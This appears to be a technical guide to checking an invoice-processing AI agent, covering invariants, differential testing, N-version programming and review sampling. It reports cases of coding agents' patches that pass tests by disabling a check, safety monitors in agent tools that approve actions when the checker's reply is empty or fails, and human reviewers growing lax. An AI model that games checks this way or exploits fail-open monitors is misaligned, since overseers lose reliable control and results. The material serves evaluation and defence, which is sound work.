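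A program tests the invoice agent by making an altered copy of an invoice and having the agent process both versions in a test ledger. If the copy lists the same items in a different order, the recorded total must not change. An agent that mistakes the last item's price for the total would usually fail this test. If the copy doubles every printed amount, including the tax and the total, the recorded total must double. An agent that reuses the total from the supplier's previous invoice would fail the second test.

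The invariant "doubling the prices before tax doubles the total" is false because tax is rounded to the cent. At a tax rate of 19%, the tax on €10.13 is €1.92, and the total is €12.05. The tax on €20.26 is €3.85, which makes the total €24.11 instead of €24.10. A check for exact doubling would therefore flag a correct record of the second invoice. Allowing a difference of one cent for each separately rounded tax amount prevents this false alarm.

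Other changes alter what the invoice means. If one line gives "10% off the item above", reordering the lines applies the discount to a different item. If a second manager must approve invoices over €5,000, the agent would be right to handle a €3,000 invoice and its doubled copy differently. The program that makes the copies should exclude such invoices, or the relation should allow for them.

Metamorphic relations can also check the information an agent gets from its tools. If the agent asks a database how many unpaid invoices are in euros, a program can ask two more questions and check that

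unpaid in euros + unpaid not in euros = all unpaid.

If the database ignores the currency and returns 400 every time, the left side is 800 and the right side is 400. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a system based on this relation in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They point out that the relation depends on every record having a value for the field. In many databases, an invoice with no currency belongs to neither group on the left, so the sum is too low even though each count is correct. Adding a third group for missing values fixes this.

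### How often the alarms are real

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2). They used 36 relations, most of which required the answer to stay the same after a change to the input, such as a paraphrase or a typo. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

The researchers then read more than 900 of the violations and judged that 62% were real errors. The sample included equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real errors among all violations could differ from 62%. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. Some changes altered the text too much when the answer should have stayed the same, and others too little when it should have changed. One relation was supposed to introduce a small spelling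 mistake, but turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Similarly, replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can properly raise the rating a model gives it.

The relations also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues had reference answers for the original questions, and the model's answer didn't match in about 37% of tests. The relation still held in most of these mismatches (27% of all tests) and failed in the rest (10%), so it missed nearly three-quarters of the answers marked wrong. The true share may differ, because some questions had several valid answers and the reference listed only one. In another 11% of tests, the original answer matched the reference but the relation failed. Some of these were false alarms, and in others the model had answered the altered question wrongly. A violation of a sound relation shows that at least one of the outputs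 is wrong, but not which one.

Chance variation adds to the uncertainty. When the researchers reran each violating test nine more times, only 28% of the violations occurred in all ten runs. The office should therefore also run the agent several times on the unaltered invoice to see how much its record varies by chance.

A model can give stable answers without giving good ones. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) tested seven models on 19 science problems, each reworded in several ways. It counted a response as stable if the rewording changed its similarity to a reference solution (maximum 1) by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, was stable in 79.6% of cases, but its average similarity was only 0.514. Hermes-4-70B was stable in 50.7% of cases but averaged 0.667. One of the changes added a contrasting scenario, which the researchers acknowledge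 doesn't strictly preserve the problem's meaning.

For agents that take actions, the wording of the reply matters less than the result. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reworded tasks such as booking a flight and checked whether the agent still reached the required final state. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the heaviest rewording tested. The runs covered only 20 different tasks. The heaviest rewording could also include corrections partway through a task, which can change what the user is asking for, so some of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the agents.

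A real violation may still be hard to fix. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads a programmer to the faulty code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the cause of a language model's error may lie in its billions of parameters. The office can change the agent's instructions or block the faulty output, but it may not be able to remove the cause.

### When to block and when to warn

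Some rules must hold on every run, while others need to hold only on most. Payment without approval is unacceptable even once, so that rule shouldn't be written as an average pass rate. Testing alone can't show that an agent always follows the rule, because tests can miss a rare fault, and an agent that breaks it on only 1% of invoices would make about 100 unapproved payments a month. A program should check for approval before each payment and block any payment without it.

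Other rules describe a standard of service. An agent could meet the completion condition above by sending every invoice to the clerk, so the office might also require it to handle at least 90% of invoices by itself. One referral to the clerk breaks nothing. Bhardwaj writes rules of this kind as

P(output satisfies the rule) ≥ θ,

where θ (theta) is the required share, here 0.9. The office then needs enough runs to tell whether the agent meets it, and the result may be inconclusive. A mistake in sorting the rules can be expensive. With a threshold of 85%, the approval rule would permit 15% of payments to go out without approval.

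The office may also be unsure of the rule itself. Suppose a program notices that one supplier's last 40 invoices were all below €2,000. A larger invoice would be unusual, but it could be correct. Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate of such a learned rule as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct examples that satisfied it. Their system blocks a result that breaks the rule only if the estimate is 1% or less, and otherwise warns the agent. With 40 invoices the estimate is 2.4%, so a larger invoice would trigger a warning. The estimate reaches 1% at 98 invoices, but it assumes that the supplier's future invoices will resemble its past ones.

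When the rule is certain, a warning to the agent may achieve very little. Dip and colleagues gave agents counting tasks and made the database return wrong counts with no error message. Without any check, agents based on seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A warning that the count had failed the check reduced this only to 70.1%. Adding to the warning that the agents could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18.2%. When the system withheld the count and refused any answer that hadn't passed the check, 1.7% of runs ended with a wrong count.

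Most of that improvement came from agents giving no answer. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, though the system did not reduce accuracy when the database worked properly. The researchers then tried six new kinds of fault without an agent, and wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. One fault made a search match other words with the same stem. The counts were wrong but still added up, so the relation held every time.

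### Checks in 40 agentic systems

Weng and colleagues used their derivation procedure to test how well real programs check language model outputs. They examined 496 model calls in 40 popular open-source systems, including coding agents, research tools and personal assistants. Nearly half of the outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code. For each call, the researchers compared the conditions in the program with those the second agent had derived without seeing it. Human reviewers checked every derived condition and verdict.

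Only 5.3% of the calls met all of their expected conditions, although 82% had a check in code both before and after. The typical call met a third of its conditions. Across the study, 63% of the expected conditions were unmet, rising to 72% for conditions on the model's reply. Usually the program checked the right property, but only for some values or in some circumstances.

Many checks tested only the form of a reply, not its meaning. Goose, a general-purpose agent, would accept a request for a tool it had never offered to the model. STORM, which writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." STORM rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it would treat a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

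The 5.3% depends on which conditions the researchers thought each call needed, and a call with four conditions fails if the program only partly enforces one. Of 1,697 gaps, the researchers found only 114 where the missing condition could contribute to an attack or a harmful error. These came from 60 underlying faults, and tests triggered 38 of those faults. However, the researchers excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a poorer result. An accounts office would care about many of those gaps, because a poorer result could be a wrong due date, which can lead to a late payment.

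A small change to the code stopped the original attack or error for all 38 faults and fixed 23 of them completely. The other 15 were harder to fix completely, in some cases because checking the missing condition required judging meaning, which can't be done with a simple rule.

Some programs had the right check but ignored its result or mishandled its failure. Skyvern, an agent that uses web browsers, correctly decided to forbid a click, but the code that performed the click never read the decision. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether an action complies with a security policy. The check allowed the action if the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request failed. The office could make the same mistake with its approval rule, so if the program can't reach the approval system, it should hold the payment until it can.

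## Comparing outputs by differential testing

When the office has no reference record for an invoice, it can have a second system, called the comparator, process the same invoice and then check whether the two records match. This is differential testing. Unlike an invariant, which tests one condition, the comparison covers every field of the record, including fields for which nobody has written a rule. But a mismatch doesn't show which record is right, so someone still has to work that out.

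### From a difference to a verdict

Suppose the office has two functions that split a bill equally among departments. Function A rounds every share down to a whole cent, then charges one leftover cent to each department from the top of the list until none are left. Function B rounds every share but the last to the nearest cent and charges the last department the rest of the bill.

The test needs inputs on which A and B might differ. Bills that leave a remainder work better than bills that divide evenly, especially with many departments, because A and B treat leftover cents differently. When a bill divides evenly, both functions return the same shares, so it is no use for comparing them. To compare two invoice agents, the office would choose documents that are easy to misread, such as credit notes and long telephone bills.

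Some differences don't matter. When splitting €100.00 among three departments, A charges the extra cent to the first and B to the last. If the office doesn't mind which department pays it, the testing program can sort each function's shares by size before comparing them, so that they match. This works only for equal splits. If the departments had different percentages, sorting would hide the error when a function charged the right amounts to the wrong departments.

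The office should list the kinds of difference it considers harmless before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse an awkward one. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, did this when comparing AI-written repairs of Java programs with the developers' own repairs. The comparison ignored differences in the wording of error messages, in output that the specification leaves open (such as the order of an unordered collection), and in anything caused by the test environment or by simulated clocks, files and networks.

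When the office tests an agent, it should keep cases whose results change from run to run. If the invoice agent produces two different records of one invoice, at least one of them is wrong. Testers of ordinary code repeat each comparison and drop the unstable ones, because a test may pass or fail depending on the time of day or the speed of the computer.

As in regression testing, the office can compare the comparator with a copy of itself to measure how often the test raises false alarms. Nafis found such copies among the repairs written by language models, which often reproduce a developer's repair exactly. On the same set of bugs, a published archive of test results listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but 2.5% of another model's, so comparing the two models on those results would have been unfair to GPT-4.

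The last step is to decide which output is right. For €7,310.57 and 13 departments, A charges two departments €562.36 and the other eleven €562.35. B charges twelve departments €562.35 and the last one €562.37. Sorting doesn't remove this difference. B is wrong because it breaks the office's rule that no two shares may differ by more than one cent. Without that rule, a developer would have to ask the bookkeepers which result they want.

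### Choosing the comparator

The choice of comparator determines what a difference means and which errors the test can't find:

| Comparator | What a difference suggests | Errors that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted program | The new program is probably wrong | Faults that the new program copied from the trusted one |
| The previous version | The update changed something | Errors that both versions make |
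| A person's solution | The person and the agent did the task differently | Misunderstandings that they share |
| A different model | At least one model is wrong, if there is one right answer | Mistakes that both models make |
| The same model, asked again | The model is unreliable on this input | Mistakes that it makes every time |

When the task is to rewrite a trusted program, the best comparator is the original program. In February 2026 the developers of the Ladybird web browser replaced the part of its JavaScript engine that translates JavaScript programs into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the engine then runs. Kling (2026), who directed the work, used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to convert this part from C++ to Rust. He gave the agents hundreds of small prompts and required the new version's output to match the old version's byte for byte. The work produced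 about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and Kling estimates that it would have taken several months by hand.

Ladybird (2026) reports that the old and new versions produced identical bytecode on 52,898 tests from test262, a public test suite for JavaScript engines, and on 12,461 of the project's own tests. Any difference counted as a fault in the new version, which made disagreements easy to settle. However, the new version must also reproduce any bug in the old one, and programs unlike those in the tests could still expose a difference. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that being able to compare with a trusted implementation makes this kind of work with agents much less risky.

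The accounts office has no such program for reading invoices, and would have little need for the agent if it did. To use differential testing, it would have to compare the agent's outputs with those of a system that also makes mistakes, such as a second agent.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose each invoice has one right record, and two agents produce different records for 600 of 10,000 invoices. At least one agent is wrong on each of the 600, so their error rates add up to at least 6%, and at least one agent has an error rate of 3% or more. The count doesn't show which agent that is, or whether one of them was wrong on all 600.

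Agreement puts no upper limit on the errors. Let x be the share of invoices on which exactly one agent is wrong, y the share on which both are wrong in different ways, and z the share on which both are wrong in the same way. Then

disagreement = x + y,

sum of the error rates = x + 2y + 2z = disagreement + y + 2z.

Bookkeepers can find x and y by checking the 600 disagreements. If they find that agent A was right on 400, agent B on 150 and neither on 50, then agent A made at least 200 errors and agent B at least 450. They still can't work out z from these figures, so the number of invoices on which both agents made the same mistake could be anywhere from zero to 9,400. To learn more, they would have to check some of the invoices on which the agents agreed.

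The calculation fails if an input has several right answers. Functions A and B assign the extra cent on a €100.00 bill to different payers, but if the office accepts either result, both are correct.

### Asking the same model again

An agent can also serve as its own comparator. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this idea to check generated code. They had a model write several programs for the same task and defined the model's incoherence on that task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs for a random input. Its error is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. Both programs come from the same model, so their expected error rates are equal, and the rule for two agents becomes

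incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

A model with an incoherence of 6% therefore has an error of at least 3%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. When at least one of a model's programs gave a wrong output on a task, the programs disagreed, on average, 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% of the time on HumanEval. There were no false alarms, because correct programs can't disagree if the task has only one right answer. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed no disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

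Incoherence is much less useful for estimating how often a model is wrong. On MBPP the average incoherence was 12%, which guarantees an average error of at least 6%, but the actual average error was 30%. Even on the tasks where all ten programs agreed, the outputs were wrong 19% of the time, compared with 5% on HumanEval. A misleading task description or a faulty reference solution could account for some of these errors, since either would make every program disagree with the reference.

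Writing more programs finds more errors, but the gains shrink. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks for about $1.76, ten detected 72% for about $8.81, and fifty detected 81% for about $43.95. Trying 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised detection only from 68% to 74%, because extra inputs can't expose a mistake that is in every program.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

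Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having different teams write separate versions of a program. In N-version programming, the teams work from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting an output whenever they agreed. Both uses depend on the versions rarely failing in the same way.

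Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A separate program that had gone through several million tests supplied the right answers.

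The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 127 such tests.

In one shared fault, the program checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot 180°. Another fault involved a function the researchers had supplied to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so that tiny rounding differences wouldn't count as failures. Four students used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the first fault to a lack of understanding of geometry and the second to a lack of understanding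 of numerical analysis, the mathematics of approximate calculation. They didn't blame the specification for either. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the main test of a million inputs, 27 of these 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

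The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, which many agents made, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three points has a radius of 13. Changing to another company's agent often didn't help. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

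Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in the million tests, and groups of three failed an average of 131 times. The difference overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very poor program caused more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. A vote among three programs can overrule a mistake made by one but not a mistake shared by two, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

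Ron and colleagues studied only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems and twelve mostly older or smaller models. Their baseline for two programs is

expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T,

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests that each program fails and T is the total number of tests. For example, programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests would share one failure on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, and on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, 72% did. Part of the overlap arises simply because some tests are harder than others, which the formula ignores.

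The researchers also compared ways of making the programs more varied. When five programs from at least two models voted, they achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Five programs from one model achieved only 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. If the office wants a second opinion on its bill-splitting function, it should ask a different model, though it can't expect the two to fail independently.

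### How often models give the same wrong answer

When two systems both fail on the same input, comparing their outputs misses the failure only if their wrong answers are identical. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how common identical errors are in multiple-choice tests. In one collection of answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

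Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both of the office's agents with better ones therefore might not make their remaining errors more independent. Some of the overlap may come from faulty answer keys, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. This could also partly explain why better models seem to share more errors.

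Shared errors can make a pair of agents look better than it is. Suppose each of the office's two agents is wrong on 400 of the 10,000 invoices, and 60% of the invoices that both get wrong have identical errors. The results then depend on how many invoices both get wrong:

| | Independent errors | Half of each agent's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents wrong | 16 | 200 |
| Records differ | about 774 | 480 |
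| Identical errors, which the comparison misses | about 10 | 120 |

The agents in the second column disagree less often, but comparing them misses twelve times as many errors. A low rate of disagreement is reassuring only if the office has other evidence that the agents make different mistakes.

### PatchDiff

In software repair, a human solution is often available for comparison. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, includes the project developers' patch (the change to the code) for each problem. But it checks an agent's patch only by running the test files that the developers changed along with their own patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents of 2024.

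The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, and 68 of the 877 patches failed. They then used their own tool, PatchDiff, to compare each patch with the developers' patch. PatchDiff finds functions that depend on the changed code, gives a language model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that one patch would pass and the other fail. If a generated test fails on both, the model can try twice to repair it. Of 133 patches used to compare tools, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none. The comparison favors PatchDiff, though, because the other two tools often couldn't produce any tests for these projects.

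PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each patch and keeps the test if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other. This filter is fairly loose, because a test that fails at random in 5% of runs on either patch would get through about 46% of the time.

In the end, 260 of the 877 patches (30%) behaved differently from the developers' patch, and 215 of these had passed all of the projects' own tests. The researchers inspected a sample of 77 of the 260:

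| Verdict | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | In one mode, a program wrongly reported that ordinary coordinates were imaginary numbers. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, so the program accepted imaginary coordinates too. |
| Correct | 4 | The generated test used an input for which the program promises no particular result. |
| Undecided | 51 | A program couldn't save a figure. After the agent's repair, the reloaded figure had lost its link to the drawing area, but the bug report didn't say whether it should keep it. |

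In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from an extra change that only the agent's patch made, compared with 4 cases where the agent left something out. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of an extra change, so a reviewer should look closely at any part of a patch that the task didn't call for.

### Why a difference is not yet an error

The developers' patch is one acceptable solution, and some of its behaviour may be incidental. Two of the four correct patches differed from it only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the problem. A test based on their patch would penalise an agent for leaving out a change that nobody had asked for.

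*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that compared patches with a reference in this way. In one of them, generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the labels were wrong and the other six differences were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from inputs the program was never meant to handle, and others from flaws or shortcuts in the reference. Wu and colleagues conclude that a difference is strong evidence of an error only if the input is valid and the expected result follows from the task's requirements.

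The office would face the same problem if it compared its agent's records with a clerk's before deciding which date to enter for each invoice.

### Reporting results when some verdicts are missing

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the 877 patches were wrong and that the agents' benchmark scores were therefore about 6 percentage points too high. The estimate assumes that the sample of 77 contains no wrong patches beyond the 22 identified. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%, and the scores would be about 18 points too high. A range of 11% to 31% therefore describes the evidence better than 11% alone, though neither figure accounts for sampling error or for wrong patches in which PatchDiff found no difference.

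Nafis proposes a similar range for comparing two repair systems. It covers the difference between their success rates under every possible combination of the missing verdicts. The comparison is decided only if one system comes out ahead in every case.

Suppose two coding agents each try to repair the same 100 faults. The first has 60 patches known to be correct and 10 undecided, and the second has 55 known to be correct and 12 undecided. On four of the faults, both agents wrote the same undecided patch. Whatever the verdict on those four, it affects both agents equally, so only 6 and 8 undecided patches matter. The first agent's lead is therefore between

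60 − (55 + 8) = −3 points and (60 + 6) − 55 = +11 points.

The comparison is open, although the common practice of counting undecided patches as wrong would give the first agent a 5-point lead.

More testing can help, but it can only prove patches wrong, not right. If new tests showed that the second agent's 8 undecided patches were wrong, the range would shrink to between +5 and +11, and the first agent would win. If they showed that the first agent's 6 were wrong, the range would be −3 to +5, and there would still be no clear winner. If both agents had started with 55 correct patches, testing could not have produced a winner, because proving every undecided patch wrong would leave them tied. Someone would have to show that at least one of those patches was correct.

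Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs in Java programs, comparing one way of choosing among the patches with 16 others. Only 3.9% of the patches had no verdict, but 4 of the 16 comparisons were undecided. Counting the patches without verdicts as wrong would have produced a winner in three of the four. Later evidence confirmed all three results, which the original data could not have done. In the fourth, the two selection methods were tied on patches known to be correct, and three rounds of testing, which took 34.7 hours of computing, didn't break the tie. A 0.8-hour rerun then broke it by showing that some patches equivalent to the developers' repairs had failed only because of faulty test records.

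## Drawing a sample of outputs for human checks

A record can satisfy every invariant and match a second agent's record and still be wrong. To find out how many such errors remain, people have to read some of the records that passed the automated checks. If they choose the records at random, a few hundred are enough to estimate the error rate for the whole month.

### The procedure

The office first has to decide which invoices the estimate will cover. All 10,000 that arrived in the month would be a good choice, because a list of finished records would leave out any the agent skipped. It also has to define what counts as an error before the review starts, or each clerk will apply a different standard. A wrong bank account matters more than a misspelt item, so the office may want to count the two separately.

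A computer then draws 300 invoices at random, each with the same chance of being picked. Taking the first 300 of the month would give too much weight to suppliers who bill early. If nobody can find the original document for one of the 300, the office should list that invoice as unresolved rather than draw a replacement, since the agent may have had trouble with it too.

Where possible, reviewers shouldn't know whether a record came from the agent or from a person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with each answer marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.59 points from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.39 points with the colleague label. The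 difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, when estimated by regression. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no clear difference. The office can hide the source by mixing in some records that clerks typed, which also shows how often reviewers reject ordinary human work.

If the clerks find six errors in the 300 records, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. That means between about 70 and 430 wrong records in the month. Correcting the six leaves the rest in the ledger. The width of the interval depends on how many records the clerks read and hardly at all on the total, so an office with 100,000 invoices would get almost the same interval if it found six errors in 300 records. Halving the width requires reading about four times as many records.

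The office should also decide beforehand how many errors in a sample would make it pause the agent. Suppose it can accept an error rate of 1% but not 3%, and pauses the agent whenever a sample of 300 contains six or more errors. It would pause an agent with a 1% error rate in about 8% of months, and one with a 3% rate in about 89%. If the office wants to be able to stop checking partway through a sample, it needs a sequential test, as it does for regressions.

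### What a clean sample proves

Finding no errors in 300 invoices doesn't mean that there are none in the other 9,700. If a share p of all records is wrong, the chance that n random records are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, p is 0.99%. An agent with a higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

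A small sample with no errors can still leave a high error rate possible. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, built a system that extracts information from clinical trial plans. To test it, they had a language model choose or write reference answers from three candidate versions. Two experts then reviewed 24 randomly chosen reference answers and confirmed all 24. By the formula above, this result alone excludes only error rates above about 12%. Excluding rates above 1% would have required 299 answers without an error.

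The sample of 24 answers also excluded the 40 in which the model had the least confidence. The experts confirmed 35 of those 40. Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that their reference answers are about as accurate as fully manual ones, but a sample of 24 is too small to establish that.

How low the limit needs to be depends on how much harm an error does. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when a person can stop checking an AI system's drafts. In his example, finding an error in a draft that has one takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with it later if nobody finds it takes 600. If the error rate is q, a minute of checking finds an error with probability of about q/5, and each error found saves 590 minutes. Checking therefore saves time overall only if q is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this,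 someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

A random sample small enough to check by hand will usually miss errors that are rare and costly. Suppose two of the month's 10,000 records would send €40,000 to the wrong account. A random sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the clerks would have to read nearly 7,800 records. It takes much less work to read every invoice above a certain amount and draw random samples only from the rest.

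### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

Reading all the large invoices and a sample of the others is a simple form of stratified sampling, in which the office divides the records into groups and samples each group separately. In risk-targeted sampling, the office reads more of the records that seem likely to be wrong.

Suppose 1,000 of the month's invoices are high-risk, perhaps because the supplier is new, and 120 of those records are wrong. Of the 9,000 ordinary records, 80 are wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. The office can spend its 300 reviews in several ways:

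| Sample | High-risk and ordinary records | Errors found on average | 95% margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 30 and 270 | 6 | ±1.6 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 30 and 270 | 6 | ±1.5 points |
| Stratified, for the best estimate | 83 and 217 | 12 | ±1.3 points |
| Risk-targeted | 200 and 100 | 25 | ±1.7 points |
| High-risk records only | 300 and 0 | 36 | No estimate |

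The risk-targeted sample finds four times as many errors as the random one, so it is better for finding records to repair. But 25 errors in 300 records is 8.3%, far above the true rate. To estimate the overall rate, the office has to weight each error by the number of records it represents. Each high-risk record in the sample stands for five records, and each ordinary one for 90. If the clerks find 24 errors among the high-risk records and one among the ordinary records, the estimate is

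24 × 5 + 1 × 90 = 210 wrong records, or 2.1%.

In general, each error found counts as 1/π errors, where π is the chance that the sample would include that record. The office must therefore know this chance for every record, and that chance must be above zero. If clerks pick whatever looks suspicious, nobody knows the chances, so no weighting can correct the estimate.

The weights are also why the risk-targeted sample has the widest margin of the four that give an estimate. One more error found among the ordinary records would raise its estimate from 210 to 300. To get the narrowest margin for a given sample size, the office would draw from each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. It would have to guess these rates from earlier months.

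*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from a separate model, with a small minimum that keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with using views alone.

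In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate use of the score made the interval 46% narrower, but very strong targeting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate targeting did. Making the risk score less accurate widened the intervals by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average because the weights depend only on the chances of selection. Similar to counting views, the accounts office could give each invoice a chance of selection proportional to its amount. It would then estimate the share of money in wrong records, and large invoices would rarely go unreviewed.

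### How many errors reviewers miss

The calculations so far assume that clerks notice every error. If they notice only a share s of errors, they find an error in a random record with probability sp, so finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that sp is below 0.99%. With s = 80%, the upper limit on p rises to 0.99%/0.8 = 1.24%.

An experiment on a similar task suggests that 80% is realistic for some errors and far too high for others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures from companies' emissions tables. Participants believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they had to apply a rule from the instructions to spot. If the office's clerks caught 31% of errors,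 a clean sample of 300 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3.2%.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. When participants had to type the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%).

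Experts can miss errors too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The medical site epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't deal with the errors adequately. At least a fifth of the outputs were wrong in both experiments, and a clerk may be less alert when only one record in fifty is wrong.

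Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

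The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to check this. They recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else look at long runs of approvals. Developers who took part in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that larger and more frequent AI-assisted changes led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

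A sample of 300 invoices is small enough that the office can have a clerk enter each one without seeing the agent's record, as when preparing a golden dataset. A program can then compare the clerk's entries with the agent's.

### Correcting for missed errors and false alarms

Reviewers also reject some correct records. Let r be the share of wrong records that they flag and f the share of correct records that they flag. If the true error rate is p, the share flagged overall is

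m = rp + f(1 − p), so p = (m − f)/(r − f).

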